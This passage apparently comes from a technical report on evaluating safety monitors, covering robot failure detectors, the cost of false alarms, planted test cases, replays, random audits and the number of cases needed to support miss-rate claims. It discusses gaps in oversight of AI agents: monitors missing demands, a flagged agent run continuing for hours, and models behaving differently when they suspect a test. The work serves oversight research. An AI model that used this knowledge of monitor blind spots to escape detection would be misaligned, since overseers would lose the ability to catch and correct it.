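There were four kinds of monitor. The first measured the time since the arm last made progress, and the second measured how jerky its commands were. The third sampled several possible actions from π0.5 and measured how much they differed. The fourth was a learned detector that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals.

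Whether an alarm came in time depended on the response, so a handover deadline applies only to a particular intervention. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 attempts on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these had a saved point from which carrying on had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. Allowing scripted recovery as well raised this to 34. But with a weakened version of the model on the easier tasks, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on and only 41 by using the script.

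For stopping and restarting, the researchers worked out the highest false-alarm probability at which acting on alarms is still worthwhile. If *p* is the share of attempts that would fail and *d* the share of failures that trigger an alarm, it is

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × (saving from a correct alarm / loss from a false one)

They assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the running time of a typical successful attempt. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time left before the robot would have given up. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, which may itself fail. The table gives the results on LIBERO-Plus for the monitor that measured time since progress.

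| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures that trigger an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of those alarms, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| Highest worthwhile false-alarm probability | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm probability | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saved about 0.09 resets and a false one added about 1.24. Acting on the alarms raised the average per completed task from about 0.30 resets to 0.38. Even with a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, acting on alarms would raise the average if the false-alarm probability exceeded about 2% to 3%.

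Five ordinary measures of detection and timing favoured these monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms was not clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons between the two. The comparisons overlap, so they are not independent tests. Every failed attempt ran out of time at step 220, so a monitor that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly by the end.

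Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also compared the monitors with simpler rules. In five of the 15 comparisons, acting on a monitor's alarms clearly cost less than raising the same number of alarms at random. This test is easy to pass, since even a monitor with its scores reversed beat random alarms. A sensor-free rule that stopped every unfinished OpenVLA-OFT attempt at step 168 cost about as much as never intervening and less than the monitor in the table.

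The results were better when failures were common. With weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the learned detector reduced penalties in three of six tests. Scripted recovery also carried a much smaller penalty for false alarms than a reset did, but on the harder tasks it still did not clearly outperform never intervening.

The main limitation is that failures in this study only wasted time. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and an alarm always came early enough to prevent it. By the same formula, the highest acceptable false-alarm probability for OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. *RESCUE* gives good reason to measure the value of interventions, but it doesn't show that alarms are a bad idea when failures are dangerous.

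### Seeded cases, replays, audits and shadow operation

The most direct way to measure misses is to plant demands and count how many get through. The tester knows the right answer to each one, and planting them in normal work tests the monitor and the operator together. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands did this for permission prompts. Planted demands mostly test detection and judgement, so a company still needs separate tests of whether a stop order takes effect.

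*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026), proposes that leading AI companies report two such measures. "Handoff" here means the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. The first measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that get past both the automated monitors and human reviewers. The second concerns major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. Agents would sometimes submit deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how often staff overrode them.

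Other fields already use planted cases to test detection. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. Apollo Research has already planted failures to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review those monitors' alerts.

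The proposed override rate measures only misses. Staff who rejected every proposal would score 100%, so companies should also report how often staff reject sound proposals. Testers should record the time of each intervention, because a late one counts as a miss. In a September 2026 incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

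Planted cases probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting cases also makes demands more common, and people tend to report demands more readily when they are common. Adding ten planted demands to the example operator's shift would double the base rate. Adding one per shift would disturb the work less, but collecting 300 cases would take 300 shifts. Planted cases can also be easier or harder than real ones, and nobody can think of every kind of demand in advance.

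Replay in simulation shows what would have happened without an intervention. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes studies that ran the same scenarios with and without a monitor, then counted the failures the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. The replay has to match the original conditions. In *RESCUE*, 3,000 test replays reproduced the robot's recorded movements exactly, but another check found that some restarts had used the wrong sensor noise, and the researchers had to rerun them. Replaying a software agent's work is harder if the work depended on a website that has since changed or a colleague who replied to an email.

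Auditing a random sample of cases that raised no alert can find misses that planted test cases don't cover. At AI companies, people review almost nothing except flagged cases. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Those reviews can reveal false alarms but not misses.

Random audits require a lot of work when demands are rare. The example monitor misses one demand per shift among about 1,950 unflagged runs. To find ten such misses, auditors would have to read about 19,500 runs, which would take 3,250 hours at ten minutes each. They would also make mistakes, and if they wrongly classified 5% of sound runs as demands, they would report about 98 false misses for every real one. A second person would therefore need to check each finding.

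Auditors can save time by checking a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this. If they read one in ten of those runs and one in 1,000 of the lower-scoring runs, each miss they find counts as ten or 1,000 respectively. This makes the estimate unstable, because finding one more miss among the lower-scoring runs raises it by 1,000.

In shadow operation, the monitor logs its alerts but nobody acts on them, so the company can see how flagged cases end. This is a good way to estimate false alarms before a monitor goes live. *RESCUE* also calculated its false-alarm rates from attempts that were allowed to finish. But shadow operation lets real demands continue, so it is acceptable only if the harm is small or another safeguard is in place. If that safeguard intervenes, the company again can't see how the case would have ended. Shadow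 operation also doesn't show how operators would respond to the alerts or how false alarms would change their behaviour.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose testers plant *n* independent demands and the system misses none. If the true miss probability were *m*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss probability that the test has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

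*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A claim that the miss probability is below 1% therefore needs about 300 demands without a miss. The RAND figure of 275 million miles follows the same rule. The example specification allows 15% of demands to be missed, so 19 demands without a miss would be enough to support a claim that the system meets it.

Each miss makes the required test longer:

| Misses in the test | Demands needed to claim less than 1% |
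|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Testers have to set the number of misses allowed before the test starts. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, the claim no longer has 95% confidence. A short test can also reject a good system. A system with a true miss probability of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 demands without a miss.

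The conservative Bayesian method can reduce the number of demands needed. If a company could justify 90% confidence that its system misses no more than 0.1% of demands, about 83 demands without a miss would support the 1% claim. But few companies will have such strong evidence about a monitor based on a language model.

The calculation assumes that the demands are independent, so 300 variations on a few ideas provide much less evidence. If testers made ten versions of each of 30 demands, and the system always caught either all ten versions of a demand or none, the test would contain only 30 independent cases. With no misses, the upper limit would be about 10% instead of 1%. *RESCUE* had a similar problem because its harder tasks were variations on ten basic ones. Allowing for this roughly doubled the width of the 95% interval for the extra cost of acting on the main monitor's alarms with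 OpenVLA-OFT.

Testers should also keep the cases secret. If developers adjust a monitor until it catches a known set of 300 demands, a perfect score on that set shows only that the adjustment worked. Testers need new cases for each claim, and these should look like ordinary work to both the operator and the agent.

A test result applies only to the versions of the agent and monitor that were tested. If the company updates either one, it can rely on the old result only to the extent that it can show the new version is no worse. In the driving example, a 20% doubt about this was enough to require more miles than the original test.

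A change in the demands can raise the miss rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system misses 1% of demands in testing, and then a tenth of its demands become a new kind, of which it misses half. Its overall miss probability rises to 5.9%. The false alarm rate can rise too. *RESCUE* set the learned detector's threshold to flag 5% of successful attempts, but on new tasks the detector flagged 26.5%.
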